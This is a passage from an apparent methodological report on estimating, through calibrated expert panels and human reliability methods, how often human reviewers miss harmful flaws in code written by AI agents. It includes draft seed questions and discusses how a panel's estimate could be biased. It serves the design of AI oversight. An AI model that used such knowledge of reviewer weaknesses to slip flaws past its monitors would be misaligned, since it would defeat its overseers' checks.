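Most of the seeds in these studies concern physical quantities, such as the speed at which particles settle. An error rate is a probability, and experts seem to find probabilities harder to estimate. *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability* (Mosleh and Feldman, 2016) compared individual experts' median estimates with the true values, using 529 predictions of probabilities or frequencies and 6,106 predictions of physical quantities. It measured each error as a ratio, so an estimate of 1% is wrong by a factor of ten if the true value is 10% or 0.1%.

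| | Probabilities | Physical quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by a factor of 2 or more | nearly 50% | 31% |
| Wrong by a factor of 10 or more | about 20% | 8% |
| Wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more | 2% | 1% |
| 80% range for the truth | 0.08 to 7 times the estimate | 0.34 to 3.5 times the estimate |
| 90% range for the truth | 0.02 to 36 times the estimate | 0.17 to 9.8 times the estimate |

Suppose one expert estimates that code reviewers miss 1% of harmful changes. Based on this record, the 80% range for the true miss rate is 0.08% to 7%, and the 90% range is 0.02% to 36%. If there are ten harmful changes a month, the 90% range means reviewers could miss anywhere from one every 40 years to three or four every month. The true value was at least ten times the estimate in about 8% of cases, so if an expert estimates 0.1% and the developer's limit is 1%, there is still roughly an 8% chance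 that the true miss rate is at or above the limit.

Mosleh and Feldman also found that experts tend to overestimate very small probabilities. When the true value was about 1 in 100,000, an estimate had nearly a 60% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten or more, and large overestimates were at least twice as common as large underestimates. When the true value was about 1 in 10, errors of a factor of two were equally common in both directions, and errors of a factor of five were more often underestimates. One likely reason is that experts who know little about an event give a figure typical of such events, which is too high if the event is exceptionally rare and too low if it is common.

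Lowering an expert's estimate because of this pattern would be a mistake, since the pattern describes events whose true probability is known to be tiny, and the developer knows only the estimate. Across all 529 predictions, experts overestimated by a factor of ten or more in 11% of cases and underestimated by that much nearly as often, in 8%. If an expert puts a miss rate at 1%, the true rate might be exceptionally low, but it might also be 10%.

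These ranges describe single estimates from individuals, and a weighted panel might do considerably better. They also don't account for the uncertainty the experts stated. The sample is less varied than it looks, because the 529 predictions concern only 67 quantities in nine subject areas, and nearly all come from the Delft database. Mosleh and Feldman gave each subject area equal weight, so one unusual subject could have changed the results noticeably. The ranges are most useful as a check on a panel. If a panel's combined 90% range for a miss rate spans only a factor of three, the developer should ask what information the experts have that earlier experts lacked.

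Combining experts' whole probability distributions reduces such errors more than averaging their single estimates. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high estimates pulled it up, but the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200. Across 49 panels, averaging the medians gave errors that were typically 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equal-weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, and weighting by performance added a further 13% or so. These comparisons are in-sample, so the benefit of weighting may be smaller.

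Averaging the experts' percentiles is no better. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which this method's statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels.

Cooke's recent work suggests that adding more experts may not solve the problem with averages either. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) finds that the percentage errors of experts' point forecasts have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than a bell curve would predict. If the true number of misses is 10 and one expert says 10,000, that expert's error of 99,900% will dominate the average error even if dozens of colleagues were nearly right. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows with simulated data that averages of such forecasts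 may never stabilize as the crowd grows.

The 2025 paper also reports that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs. If a developer tells a reviewer that eight security engineers independently put the miss rate at about 1%, their agreement is, on Cooke's evidence, little reason to think they are right. The reviewer would learn more from how those engineers did on the seed questions.

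## How other industries estimate human error

Engineers in nuclear power, rail and construction have estimated human error rates for decades, in work they call human reliability analysis. They identify the mistakes people could make in a job, estimate how often people will make them and work out the consequences. The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors on a defined task divided by the number of opportunities for error. A code reviewer's miss rate is an HEP in which each harmful change is an opportunity for error and each one the reviewer accepts is an error.

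### How analysts calculate an error rate

The analyst first defines the task, often by splitting it into steps. Each step has a nominal HEP, the error rate when no special condition makes the step harder or easier. The analyst then multiplies the nominal HEP by a number for each performance shaping factor, such as fatigue or good training:

HEP = nominal HEP × M₁ × M₂ × …

Multipliers above 1 raise the error rate and those below 1 lower it. In an invented example, an engineer looking for a missing password check overlooks it once in 1,000 times under ordinary conditions. Being new to the software multiplies that rate by 3, and a tight deadline by 5. The HEP is then 0.001 × 3 × 5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Removing the deadline would lower it to 0.3%, so the calculation can also help the company decide what to change.

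When the nominal rate is high, multiplication can give an error probability above 100%. At a nominal rate of 10%, the same two multipliers give 150%. The analyst could multiply the odds instead, which turns 1 to 9 into 15 to 9, or 62.5%. That keeps the result below 100%, but it doesn't show that inexperience and deadlines combine in this way. Most measured error rates for people judging AI output are well above 10%, so anyone who applied the formula to overseers would soon run into this problem.

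The nominal rates and multipliers usually come from published tables. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains a large set and presents a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. According to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), the analyst breaks a task into small elements, looks up a nominal HEP for each one, adjusts it for the conditions and allows for one error making another more likely. The analyst then draws a tree diagram of every path to failure and adds up the paths' probabilities. The method is thorough but slow, and analysts may need one or two weeks of training.

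HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. It sorts tasks into general types, each with a nominal error rate, and lists conditions that make errors more likely, each with a multiplier. According to Bell and Holroyd, SPAR-H builds on HEART. SPAR-H is a simplified method that the US regulator uses when it does not need a detailed analysis.

Many of the numbers in these tables are themselves expert judgments. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) says that the THERP estimates were generally extrapolated from partly related measurements or based on the opinion of the people who wrote the handbook. HEART was developed when there was little data on human reliability. A later search of about 35,000 papers found only 175 usable sources of data on HEART's general task types, but these supported most of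 its original nominal rates.

The multipliers are less settled. *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors* (Ren, Nane and colleagues, 2024) compared them across 12 methods and studies and found no consensus. For poor checking, supervision and procedures, the largest multiplier is 5 in HEART and 50 in both THERP and SPAR-H. With a nominal error rate of 0.1%, those multipliers give 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit in the code review example, and 5%, which is above it. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods cover different industries and tasks and define the factors differently. But a developer could choose the method that gives the answer it wants, and a reviewer of the safety case would have trouble showing that the choice was wrong.

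### Tests against other estimates and real errors

In 1997, Barry Kirwan and his colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a nuclear industry method called JHEDI. Bell and Holroyd report that all three were reasonably accurate and that none did better than the others.

In validation studies like the 22 that Kirwan reviewed, "reasonably accurate" often means within a factor of ten of the observed rate. An estimate of 1% passes this test if the true rate is anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. About four in five of the direct probability estimates that Mosleh and Feldman collected would pass. This may be accurate enough for finding the weakest step in a procedure. But if there are ten harmful code changes a month, an overseer with a miss rate of 0.1% would miss one about every eight years, while an overseer with a miss rate of 10% would miss one every month.

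The US regulator also considered asking experts for error rates directly, without tables. Seaver and Stillwell described five procedures for this. They thought controlled observation would clearly be better, but it would be slow and expensive at a working plant, if possible at all. Regulators also needed numbers soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Seaver and Stillwell's review of other fields gave mixed support for relying on experts' probability estimates. Weather forecasters estimated probabilities very accurately, and doctors and nurses did fairly well, but financial experts often did no better than random guessing. Even the forecasters lost their accuracy outside their own speciality. Seaver and Stillwell also warned that people tend to overestimate the probability of events with severe consequences, and that many elicitation methods work badly for very small probabilities.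 Both warnings apply to a panel estimating how often reviewers miss a serious security flaw.

In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) tried two of the procedures on 19 instructors from the nuclear industry. The instructors had watched many operators deal with simulated accidents, and they judged 35 tasks. In one procedure, they estimated each error probability directly. In the other, they saw the tasks in pairs and said which task's error was more likely. The researchers used these comparisons to place the tasks on a scale, then converted the scale into probabilities using a few "anchor" tasks that already had estimates.

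The results of the two procedures agreed closely. The logarithms of their probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 for tasks involving whole systems and 0.89 for tasks involving single components. Comer and colleagues concluded that the nuclear industry should seriously consider using expert judgment.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 19 people made both sets of judgments, and any mistaken belief they shared would affect both. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a large error in the overall level, since it would still have been 0.94 if every direct estimate had been ten times too low. The two procedures gave similar levels for the system tasks, but the researchers had used the instructors' own direct estimates as the anchors for those tasks.

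Agreement with other sources was lower. The direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the THERP handbook, which itself contained a good deal of judgment. The instructors' direct estimates agreed moderately with one another, at about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulator experiments had produced estimates for only four of the tasks. Comer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the actual error rates, so they could not test whether the instructors' judgments predicted them.

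*A Study of Expert Judgment on Human Error Probability* (1988) compared expert estimates with observed error rates in a simulated automated factory. People controlled the factory under 12 conditions, which varied their incentives, their workload and how often machines broke down. Six specialists in human factors judged how much each of these affected the chance of failure. The researchers converted the judgments into probabilities with an equation derived from data, but the results matched the observed rates poorly. This made the researchers more doubtful that judgment could make up for missing data.

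The 1988 result is limited evidence because it comes from one simulated task and six experts, whom nobody had tested on seed questions. Part of the error may also come from the conversion, since the experts judged relative effects rather than error rates. Still, the result shows that specialists who understand human error in general can misjudge it on a specific task, and a panel on code review would probably include such specialists.

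A later, larger study, described by the NRC, involved teams from ten countries and compared the predictions of several human reliability methods with the performance of real crews in a Norwegian control room simulator. In an American follow-up, several teams applied each method so that researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. A developer could copy this design by asking two teams to predict independently how well reviewers would detect a set of planted flaws. If the predictions differed by a factor of ten, the safety case could hardly rely on either.

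### A Dutch panel on construction errors

Ren and colleagues used the classical model to estimate how working conditions affect errors in structural design and construction. They invited 24 experts from the Dutch construction industry and used the answers of 14, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. Each expert answered alone in a 90-minute online session. The experts were in two panels of seven, and each panel answered a different set of questions, with some questions in both sets.

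The ten seed questions were about errors on specific tasks, such as how often people would read the wrong value from a table in 100,000 readings, or how often workers would remove temporary supports too early. The true answers came from surveys of the Australian construction industry between 1982 and 1993.

For the target questions, the experts considered a checking task with a known nominal HEP of 0.11%. They estimated how many errors people would make in 100,000 attempts if one condition, such as workload, was bad, and how many if it was good. Dividing the estimated error rate by 0.11% gives the multiplier. The table shows seven of the 14 conditions, including those that seem most relevant to people overseeing AI systems.

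| Condition | Multiplier when bad: median (90% range) | Error rate at that median | Median multiplier when good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty (fatigue, poor mental state) | 25.9 (2.7 to 50) | 2.9% | 0.56 |
| Organisation (unstable, unclear responsibilities) | 23.5 (1.4 to 90) | 2.6% | 0.87 |
| Fragmentation (frequent staff changes, no overview) | 19.2 (1.4 to 56) | 2.1% | 0.87 |
| Stress (high workload, too little time) | 12.1 (1.0 to 50) | 1.3% | 0.74 |
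| Trust (over-reliance on others) | 9.8 (1.1 to 25) | 1.1% | 0.66 |
| Quality control (poor checking and procedures) | 8.6 (1.1 to 89) | 0.9% | 0.77 |
| Professional competence | 8.3 (1.4 to 233) | 0.9% | 0.83 |

Bad conditions raised the estimated error rate much more than good conditions lowered it. The largest increase was about 26-fold, while the most helpful condition, low complexity, only cut the rate to 0.41 of its nominal value. If code review follows a similar pattern, a company would reduce errors more by preventing exhaustion and confusion than by improving conditions that are already adequate.

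However, the ranges are very wide. The panel's 90% range for over-reliance on others corresponds to an error rate between 0.12% and 2.7%. Ren and colleagues also suggest that experts may have misread "fitness for duty" as suitability for the job, which would help explain why they rated it as more harmful than a lack of competence.

The experts judged one condition at a time, so the study provides no evidence that the multipliers can be combined. Applying the formula to the medians gives an error rate of 67% for a tired person in a chaotic organisation. If the work is also fragmented, the rate is about 1,280%, which is impossible. Ren and colleagues also assume that each condition has the same effect on every task in design and construction, and say future research must check this. A developer who borrowed the workload multiplier would be extending that assumption from checking building work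 to reading code.

One expert on the first panel had by far the most influence on that panel's performance-weighted results because their statistical accuracy was high. Optimising the cut-off for the first panel, or for all 14 experts together, removed every other expert. The resulting 90% ranges missed the true answers to two of the ten seed questions, one about weak concrete and the other about the early removal of supports. The ranges from the other combinations that Ren and colleagues examined for those two questions contained the true answers.

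Relying on one person also left a gap in the first panel's optimised distribution, because the expert thought that low stress would not reduce errors and left that question blank. Ren and colleagues based their published multipliers on item weights without the optimised cut-off. That was sensible because it kept information from other experts, although the leading expert still had a large influence wherever the first panel had answered.

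On the second panel, one of the two most influential experts gave wide ranges on the seeds but noticeably narrower ones on the targets. The seeds therefore tested this expert's cautious estimates and gave little reason to trust the more confident ones. Equal weights also did better than global performance weights on this panel, even on the seeds used to set the performance weights.

Ren and colleagues describe their seed questions as the "least desirable" kind, because they concern a neighbouring subject and past events. The questions also did not specify Australia or the 1980s, so an expert who correctly believed that Dutch builders now make fewer mistakes could have received less weight for that belief. Four of the ten questions concerned errors in placing reinforcing bars, so one wrong belief about that task could have counted against an expert four times.

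The seeds also tested a different skill from the one the targets needed. For the seeds, experts estimated how often people make certain mistakes, while for the targets they estimated how much a condition changes that frequency. An expert could know the usual error rate in reading a table but have little idea how fatigue affects it. Even so, the Australian surveys recorded errors people had actually made, which is a significant strength of the study.

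### A Korean panel on railway errors

Yang, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, applied the classical model to four groups of South Korean railway workers. Their 16 experts came from universities, research institutes, training agencies and the railways themselves, and averaged 29 years' experience. An analyst met each expert in person. The experts answered two questionnaires, one about nominal error rates and one about multipliers, each with nine seed questions.

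The first questionnaire distinguished between diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong, and action, which means carrying out a task. The combined results were:

| Worker and task | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train operator, diagnosis | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 1.23% |
| Train operator, action | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.62% |
| Traffic controller, diagnosis | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
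| Traffic controller, action | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.35% |
| Maintenance worker, diagnosis | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| Maintenance worker, action | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.35% |
| Track worker, diagnosis | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 1.23% |
| Track worker, action | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.35% |

Workload had the largest multiplier in the second questionnaire. Very poor workload had a median multiplier of 14, with a 90% range of 4 to 56, and poor workload had a median of 6.4. A good work process had the lowest median multiplier, 0.26, just below good procedures at 0.28. The workload figures are close to the Dutch median of 12 for stress. The panels agreed less about good procedures, where the Dutch multiplier was 0.77, but the Dutch question also covered good checking and supervision.

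The study's main weakness is its seed questions. In the first questionnaire, the "true" answers to three seeds came from THERP and the other six from RARA, a railway handbook of human error rates. The answers for the multipliers came from RARA and studies that used it. So an expert could score well by knowing the handbooks or by thinking like the people who wrote them.

Suppose the handbook gives a 1% error rate for a task, but Korean drivers actually make the error 0.1% of the time. An expert who has watched thousands of journeys might give percentiles of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.3%, and the scoring would count this as a miss. An expert who had studied the handbook would get the weight instead, and the panel's answers to the target questions would move towards the handbook. That agreement would then look like independent confirmation. Some handbook values come from observed errors, so the seed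 questions test more than agreement with the handbook. But the weights cannot show how much of an expert's score comes from knowing railways and how much from knowing earlier estimates.

The wording was also vague. One seed was the "probability of human error" by a worker doing a familiar, regularly repeated task. Two experts could imagine very different tasks and different errors. The Dutch seeds were counts of a specified error in a specified task, which is much closer to what Cooke and Goossens recommend.

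Yang and colleagues do not report scores for any expert or for the combined distribution, so readers cannot tell whether the weights favoured well-calibrated experts or only the least badly calibrated ones, as happened in the study of political violence. The percentiles for the error rates are all round numbers, such as 0.1% and 2%, while many of those for the multipliers are not, such as 5.593. Mixing several people's distributions seldom produces round numbers, so one expert may have received all the weight for the error rates.

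### Why a mean can exceed the 95th percentile

Four of the eight mean error rates are higher than their 95th percentiles. The mean for maintenance workers' diagnosis, for example, is 0.28%, although the panel gave a 95% probability that the rate was below 0.1%. A mean can exceed the 95th percentile when the distribution has a long upper tail, so these figures are not necessarily mistakes. If 19 crews out of 20 have an error rate of 0.1% and the other has a rate of 5%, the average is about 0.35%, more than three times the rate of nearly every crew.

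The railway panel's long tail seems to come from the classical model itself, which spreads the last 5% of the probability evenly up to a ceiling slightly above the panel's highest answer.

If the highest answer for maintenance workers' diagnosis was 10%, the usual extension would put the ceiling at 11%. The last 5% of the probability would then lie between 0.1% and 11%, with an average of about 5.6%, and would contribute 0.05 × 5.6%, or 0.28%, to the mean, which is almost exactly the published figure. The rest of the distribution contributes almost nothing, partly because the same extension stretches the bottom of the range to about −1%, an impossible error rate. A highest answer of 10% also reproduces the other seven published means almost exactly, so this is very likely what happened.

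The mean therefore depends heavily on one extreme answer, even if the expert who gave it had no weight. If the highest answer had been 1% instead of 10%, the mean would have fallen from 0.28% to about 0.05%, while the three percentiles would have stayed the same. The means also differ less between tasks than the medians do. Maintenance workers' median error rate is ten times higher for action than for diagnosis, but their mean error rate is only about 1.2 times higher.

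A developer cannot avoid the problem by ignoring the mean, because the expected number of harmful changes that get through depends on it. A panel could easily give a 95th percentile of 0.8%, below the developer's 1% limit, while its mean is above the limit. The analyst should find out whether the experts believe the upper tail is that heavy or the method created it. Asking for a 99th percentile would help, as would agreeing on a ceiling with the experts in advance. A logarithmic scale would at least prevent negative error rates.

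### What current guidance asks for

Expert judgment is still a normal source of human error rates. *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025) attributes its use to the scarcity of empirical data, the same reason Seaver and Stillwell gave in 1983. In *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* (2005), however, Boring, Gertman and colleagues told analysts at the US regulator to use elicitation only when other vetted information was inadequate. They considered it an inappropriate substitute for data that experiments or operating records could supply. By that standard, a developer would have to plant flaws and count how many the overseer misses before asking a panel to estimate any error rate that such a test could measure.

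Recent British guidance puts more emphasis on how an estimate is produced. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026) warns that the methods may look straightforward but need significant expertise to apply credibly. It covers the choice of method, the analyst's qualifications, the link with qualitative analysis, and the evidence an independent assessor will want.

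The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, expects companies to base any error probability on a qualitative task analysis. Its guide *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) says this analysis should cover what people have to do, what information they have and how much time they get. The company should also justify its method of calculation and test how far the result depends on its assumptions. Under ONR's principles, a safety case can rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information and suitable training. At existing facilities, the operator must also have written procedures.

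A company whose engineers review AI-written code could compare the time they have with the time they need before convening an expert panel. An engineer who reviews 50 changes in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each. If finding a certain kind of flaw takes half an hour of tracing data through several programs, reviewers will miss nearly every flaw of that kind. The company should then change the job, because neither a workload multiplier nor an expert estimate would make the reviews an effective safeguard against those flaws.

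## Writing seed questions for an oversight panel

The Dutch and Korean panels took their seed questions from existing figures, namely old Australian surveys and a handbook's error rates. A developer that convenes a panel on code review has a better option, which is to pay for new trials of reviewers, keep the results secret until the experts have answered, and then use those results as the true answers.

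### What makes a good seed

According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), seed questions are used to check each expert, set the experts' weights, and compare ways of combining their judgments. A seed question should have an observed answer that the experts don't know, draw on the same knowledge as the target question, and take the same form.

The easiest way to get a seed question with an observed answer is to ask for a count in a particular trial. Suppose reviewers approve 12 of 200 planted flaws. Their underlying miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, but the count is known, and experts can allow for chance in the percentiles they give for it.

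Experts should be uncertain about the answer to a seed question but able to make an educated guess, which is the loose test Cooke and Goossens suggest. Hanea and Nane add that a seed question should make experts weigh several sources of uncertainty at once, as the target question does, rather than test memory alone.

General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, make poor seed questions. Colson and Cooke say that experts answer them no better than other people do, and that scores on them do not predict how well experts judge questions in their own field. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers did significantly better than the students on technical questions, but not on general ones.

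The form of a seed question matters because skill at one kind of estimate may not extend to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Seeds for the code review panel should therefore ask for percentiles of a count, as the target question does.

A seed can closely resemble the target and still be unsuitable because its answer is likely to be zero. Suppose the developer plants 40 flaws in its own engineers' work over four months and asks the panel how many the engineers will approve. If the true miss rate is 1%, the answer will be zero about two times in three. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues showed how zeros can distort scores. They scored 58 people on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef.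 Two of the true answers were zero, but the scoring required every percentile to be slightly above zero, so both answers fell below everyone's range. Correcting for this raised the typical group's statistical accuracy from 0.36 or less to more than 0.53. The researchers advise against using counts that are often zero.

### Where the answers can come from

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by whether anyone has observed the answer yet. The examples here apply their scheme to code review.

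| | Future result | Past result |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target | Most desirable: next month's trial of engineers reviewing an agent's code | Reasonably desirable: last year's unpublished trial |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable: next month's audit of a pharmacy's checks | Last resort: an old audit of the same kind |

Future results make good seed questions because nobody can look them up. Colson and Cooke describe a good example, a panel on invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. The panel's 13 seed questions covered quantities such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which official reports published only after the experts had answered. The target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species.

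A developer can get the answer to a seed question by commissioning a trial that takes a few weeks, while ecologists have to wait for someone to collect the data. Hemming and colleagues had trouble finding questions about the reef that anyone could answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely.

Past results can also work as seeds if they are hard to find. Colson and Cooke suggest using unpublished data or unusual subgroups of public data. For example, a published trial might report the total number of flaws its reviewers missed, and the analyst could use the raw data to count those missed by first-year engineers. *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (Hemming, Hanea and Burgman, 2022) recommends weighting the experts equally if the analyst cannot find any relevant seeds.

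### How many seeds a panel needs

Cooke originally advised eight to ten seed questions. Most of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed used ten, and none used more than 17. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a panel that has at least a day and at most 35 target questions. They say this recommendation comes from practical experience, since nobody has properly studied how quickly experts tire.

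A simple count shows why ten is rather few. Even if an expert's 90% ranges are exactly right, Colson and Cooke calculate, bad luck will put three or more of ten true answers outside them 7% of the time, and four or more 1% of the time. An analyst who wants no more than a 5% chance of faulting a good expert must therefore allow three answers outside the ranges, and fault the expert only at four. The same calculation for other numbers of seeds gives:

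| Seeds | Answers outside the ranges needed to fault an expert | Chance of faulting an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 70% of the time | The same, if they contain it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 83% |
| 15 | 5 | 48% | 94% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 99% |
| 30 | 7 | 84% | over 99% |

Ten seeds will usually expose a badly overconfident expert, but they will fail to expose a moderately overconfident one about two times in three.

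Statistical accuracy scores also change in large steps when there are few seeds. With the 13 questions about the reef, the highest possible score was 0.93, and one extra answer outside the range reduced it to 0.53. Cooke and Goossens warn that even with 20 seeds, removing one can change an expert's score by a factor of two. They tell analysts to always check how removing each seed changes the results.

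More seeds separate the experts more sharply, which is not always helpful. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 in the four intervals scores 0.10 on 10 seeds. With the same proportions on 20 seeds, the score is 0.006. As scores spread out, one expert can receive nearly all the weight, even if all the experts did poorly.

This may help explain a puzzling result in Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*. In their cross-validation, performance weights beat equal weights regardless of the number of seeds, unlike in Colson and Cooke's rerun on newer panels. But Eggstaff et al. also suggest that performance weights may lose their advantage above some maximum number of seeds.

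In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, De Nooy (2025) removed one seed at a time from 49 panels with 7 to 21 seeds each. The statistical accuracy of item-weighted combinations was steadier in panels with 17 or more seeds, but global weights showed no clear trend. The number of experts made more difference than the number of seeds. Taken together, this work supports using 15 to 20 seeds on an oversight panel but does not establish a precise number.

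### Independence and range

It is safer to use one seed from each trial, and to vary the companies, the agents and the people who write the planted flaws. Asking 15 questions about one trial would be easier, but the scoring would then treat one careless team's results as many separate surprises.

Some dependence between an expert's answers will remain, because one wrong belief, such as that AI-written code is easy to check, can distort half the answers.

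The answers should also cover several orders of magnitude. Most measured miss rates for people judging AI output are above 10%, while the developer's limit is 1%. An expert could do well on questions based on those measurements by remembering that people miss a lot, without showing an ability to tell a 1% miss rate from a 0.1% one. Trials with planted flaws are too small to measure rates that low, but business records sometimes cover tens of thousands of cases.

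### Ten draft seeds

These draft questions are for the code review panel. Each asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a count. Unless otherwise stated, the reviewers are software engineers who have worked on the code for at least two years and review about 50 changes a day, with automated test results but no AI help. "Harmful flaw" means the same as in the target question. The analyst would add the agent's version and the dates, and replace the invented comparison figures with real ones.

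1. *Twenty engineers each review 100 changes written by an AI agent. Of these 2,000 changes, 200 have a planted harmful flaw, but the engineers know only that some do. How many of the 200 do they approve?* An independent team would run this trial after the panel had answered. It tests whether an expert has a realistic idea of how often competent reviewers miss flaws.

2. *A group of engineers reviews 400 changes, half of which have a harmful flaw, and approves 24 of the 200 flawed ones. A similar group reviews 4,000 changes, including the same 200. How many of the 200 does the second group approve?* The answer would come from a trial that takes the second group about 80 working days in total. It tests how far experts adjust for rarity, although one flaw in 20 is still far more than one in 1,000.

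3. *Two engineers separately review each of 300 changes that have a harmful flaw, mixed with acceptable changes. The first reviewer approves 45 of the 300, and so does the second. How many do both approve?* A company that already requires two reviews could supply the answer by planting flaws. If the errors were purely random, both would approve about seven. If they were entirely systematic, both would approve the same 45. The question tests what experts believe about flaws that every reviewer tends to overlook.

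4. *Engineers review 150 harmful flaws that programmers wrote by accident and 150 that an AI agent wrote, without knowing who wrote which. They approve 30 of the programmers' flaws. How many of the agent's do they approve?* An analyst would take the flaws from companies' repair records and show them to engineers elsewhere. This tests whether experts can predict how hard an agent's flaws are to spot, but only for flaws that somebody eventually caught.

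5. *Engineers who see only the code approve 20 of 150 changes that have a harmful flaw. A similar group also sees the agent's note on the purpose of each change. How many of the same 150 does this group approve?* A trial would supply the answer, which depends on how strongly an agent's account of its own work influences reviewers.

6. *During a trial, engineers privately record anything that worries them about a change. They approve 100 changes that have a harmful flaw. In how many of these had they recorded a worry about the flaw?* The answer would come from the engineers' records. The target question counts flaws that a reviewer notices but approves anyway, and this is the only draft that tests them. Keeping a record may make people more cautious, so experts would have to allow for that.

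7. *Starting on 1 March, engineers at a named company approve 10,000 changes written by an AI agent. How many do they approve within one minute of opening them?* The company's review software would record the times. An expert needs to know how rushed ordinary reviewing is.

8. *Consider the first 200 security flaws that a named group of open-source projects repairs after 1 March. How many had been in released versions for more than two years?* The code of these projects is public, so anyone could work out the answer from its history. The question tests whether experts appreciate how long a flaw can escape notice.

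9. *Ordinary reviewers have approved 100 changes that have a planted harmful flaw. A senior security engineer then spends an hour on each one, knowing that it has a flaw. In how many does the engineer fail to find it?* This would follow one of the trials at a separate company. It bears on the part of the target that is hardest to estimate, the flaws that no available expert would recognise.

10. *A hospital pharmacy rechecks 100,000 prescriptions that a pharmacist has already checked and approved. In how many does it find the wrong drug or the wrong dose?* The answer would come from an unpublished audit. The subject is only adjacent, but the question tests whether experts can estimate the frequency of a rare error that gets past a check.

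The developer could reach 15 seed questions by repeating some of the trials with other teams and agents, especially the trials on rarity and on the agent's own flaws. At least two people who know the subject should review the questions, as Hemming and colleagues advise. Hanea and Nane say anyone who helps write the seeds can't then serve as an expert.

### Keeping the answers secret

Analysts have to exclude from the scoring any expert who may have seen the answers, as happened on the Australian defence panel. To prevent this problem, Hanea and Nane supervise experts while they answer seeds whose answers already exist. Each remote expert answers these seeds in a video call with the facilitator and can finish the target questions alone later. Seeds about future results don't need this precaution.

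AI models make supervision more important, because an expert working alone could have a model find the published study within seconds. If the question is about a trial that nobody has run yet, there is no result to find. A model could still predict the outcome from earlier trials, but the expert could do the same, and that is a legitimate way to answer.

The analyst should apply the same rule on AI use to the seed and target questions, and record which experts used which models. If experts could use AI models only on the targets, their seed scores would describe a different way of working. Several experts who rely on the same model will also share its errors, and averaging their answers will not remove those errors. An outside reviewer would have particular reason to object if the model came from the developer whose agent the panel was assessing.

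When a trial finishes before the panel meets, the team running it can seal the results by giving them to a third party. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the results file. If anyone later changed the file, the code would no longer match.

Experts will usually recognise a question about a past trial as a seed. Seeds about future trials are harder to tell from targets, and Hanea and Nane describe questionnaires that mix seeds and targets in random order. One reason they give is that experts tire and concentrate less well towards the end. Mixing would also make it harder for an expert to be cautious on the seeds and bold on the targets, as one influential Dutch construction expert was. But the experts then can't see their scores before they answer the targets. Practice questions on another subject, such as the weather, can give them some feedback first.

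### Preventing a biased choice of seeds

A developer could bias the panel through its choice of seed questions without falsifying anything. If it runs 30 trials and uses only the ten in which reviewers missed the fewest flaws, experts who expect few misses will score best and receive the most weight, which will lower the panel's estimate of the miss rate. Easy seeds cause a different bias, because if every expert does well on statistical accuracy, the information score decides the weights and the experts with the narrowest ranges gain influence.

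The best protection against cherry-picking is for an independent analyst to choose the seeds and register the plan before anyone sees a result. The plan should specify every trial, the exact wording of the questions, the cut-off for the weights, the background scale, and the combined distribution that the safety case will use. Every listed trial then counts, whatever its result, unless it fails for a reason given in the plan, such as reviewers discovering which flaws were planted.

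Cooke and Goossens want stakeholders as well as experts to commit to the method in advance. The commitment would apply equally to a developer who dislikes a high estimate and a critic who dislikes a low one.

New models will gradually make the seeds less relevant. A trial of last year's agent is still a fair test if the question names the agent, but an expert who can predict how often reviewers miss that agent's flaws may know little about the flaws of its successor. The trials should therefore take place within a few months of the panel. A major new version of the agent may require another panel with new seeds, because Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions after a panel. This would be expensive for a developer that releases several models a year.

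### Who should be on the panel

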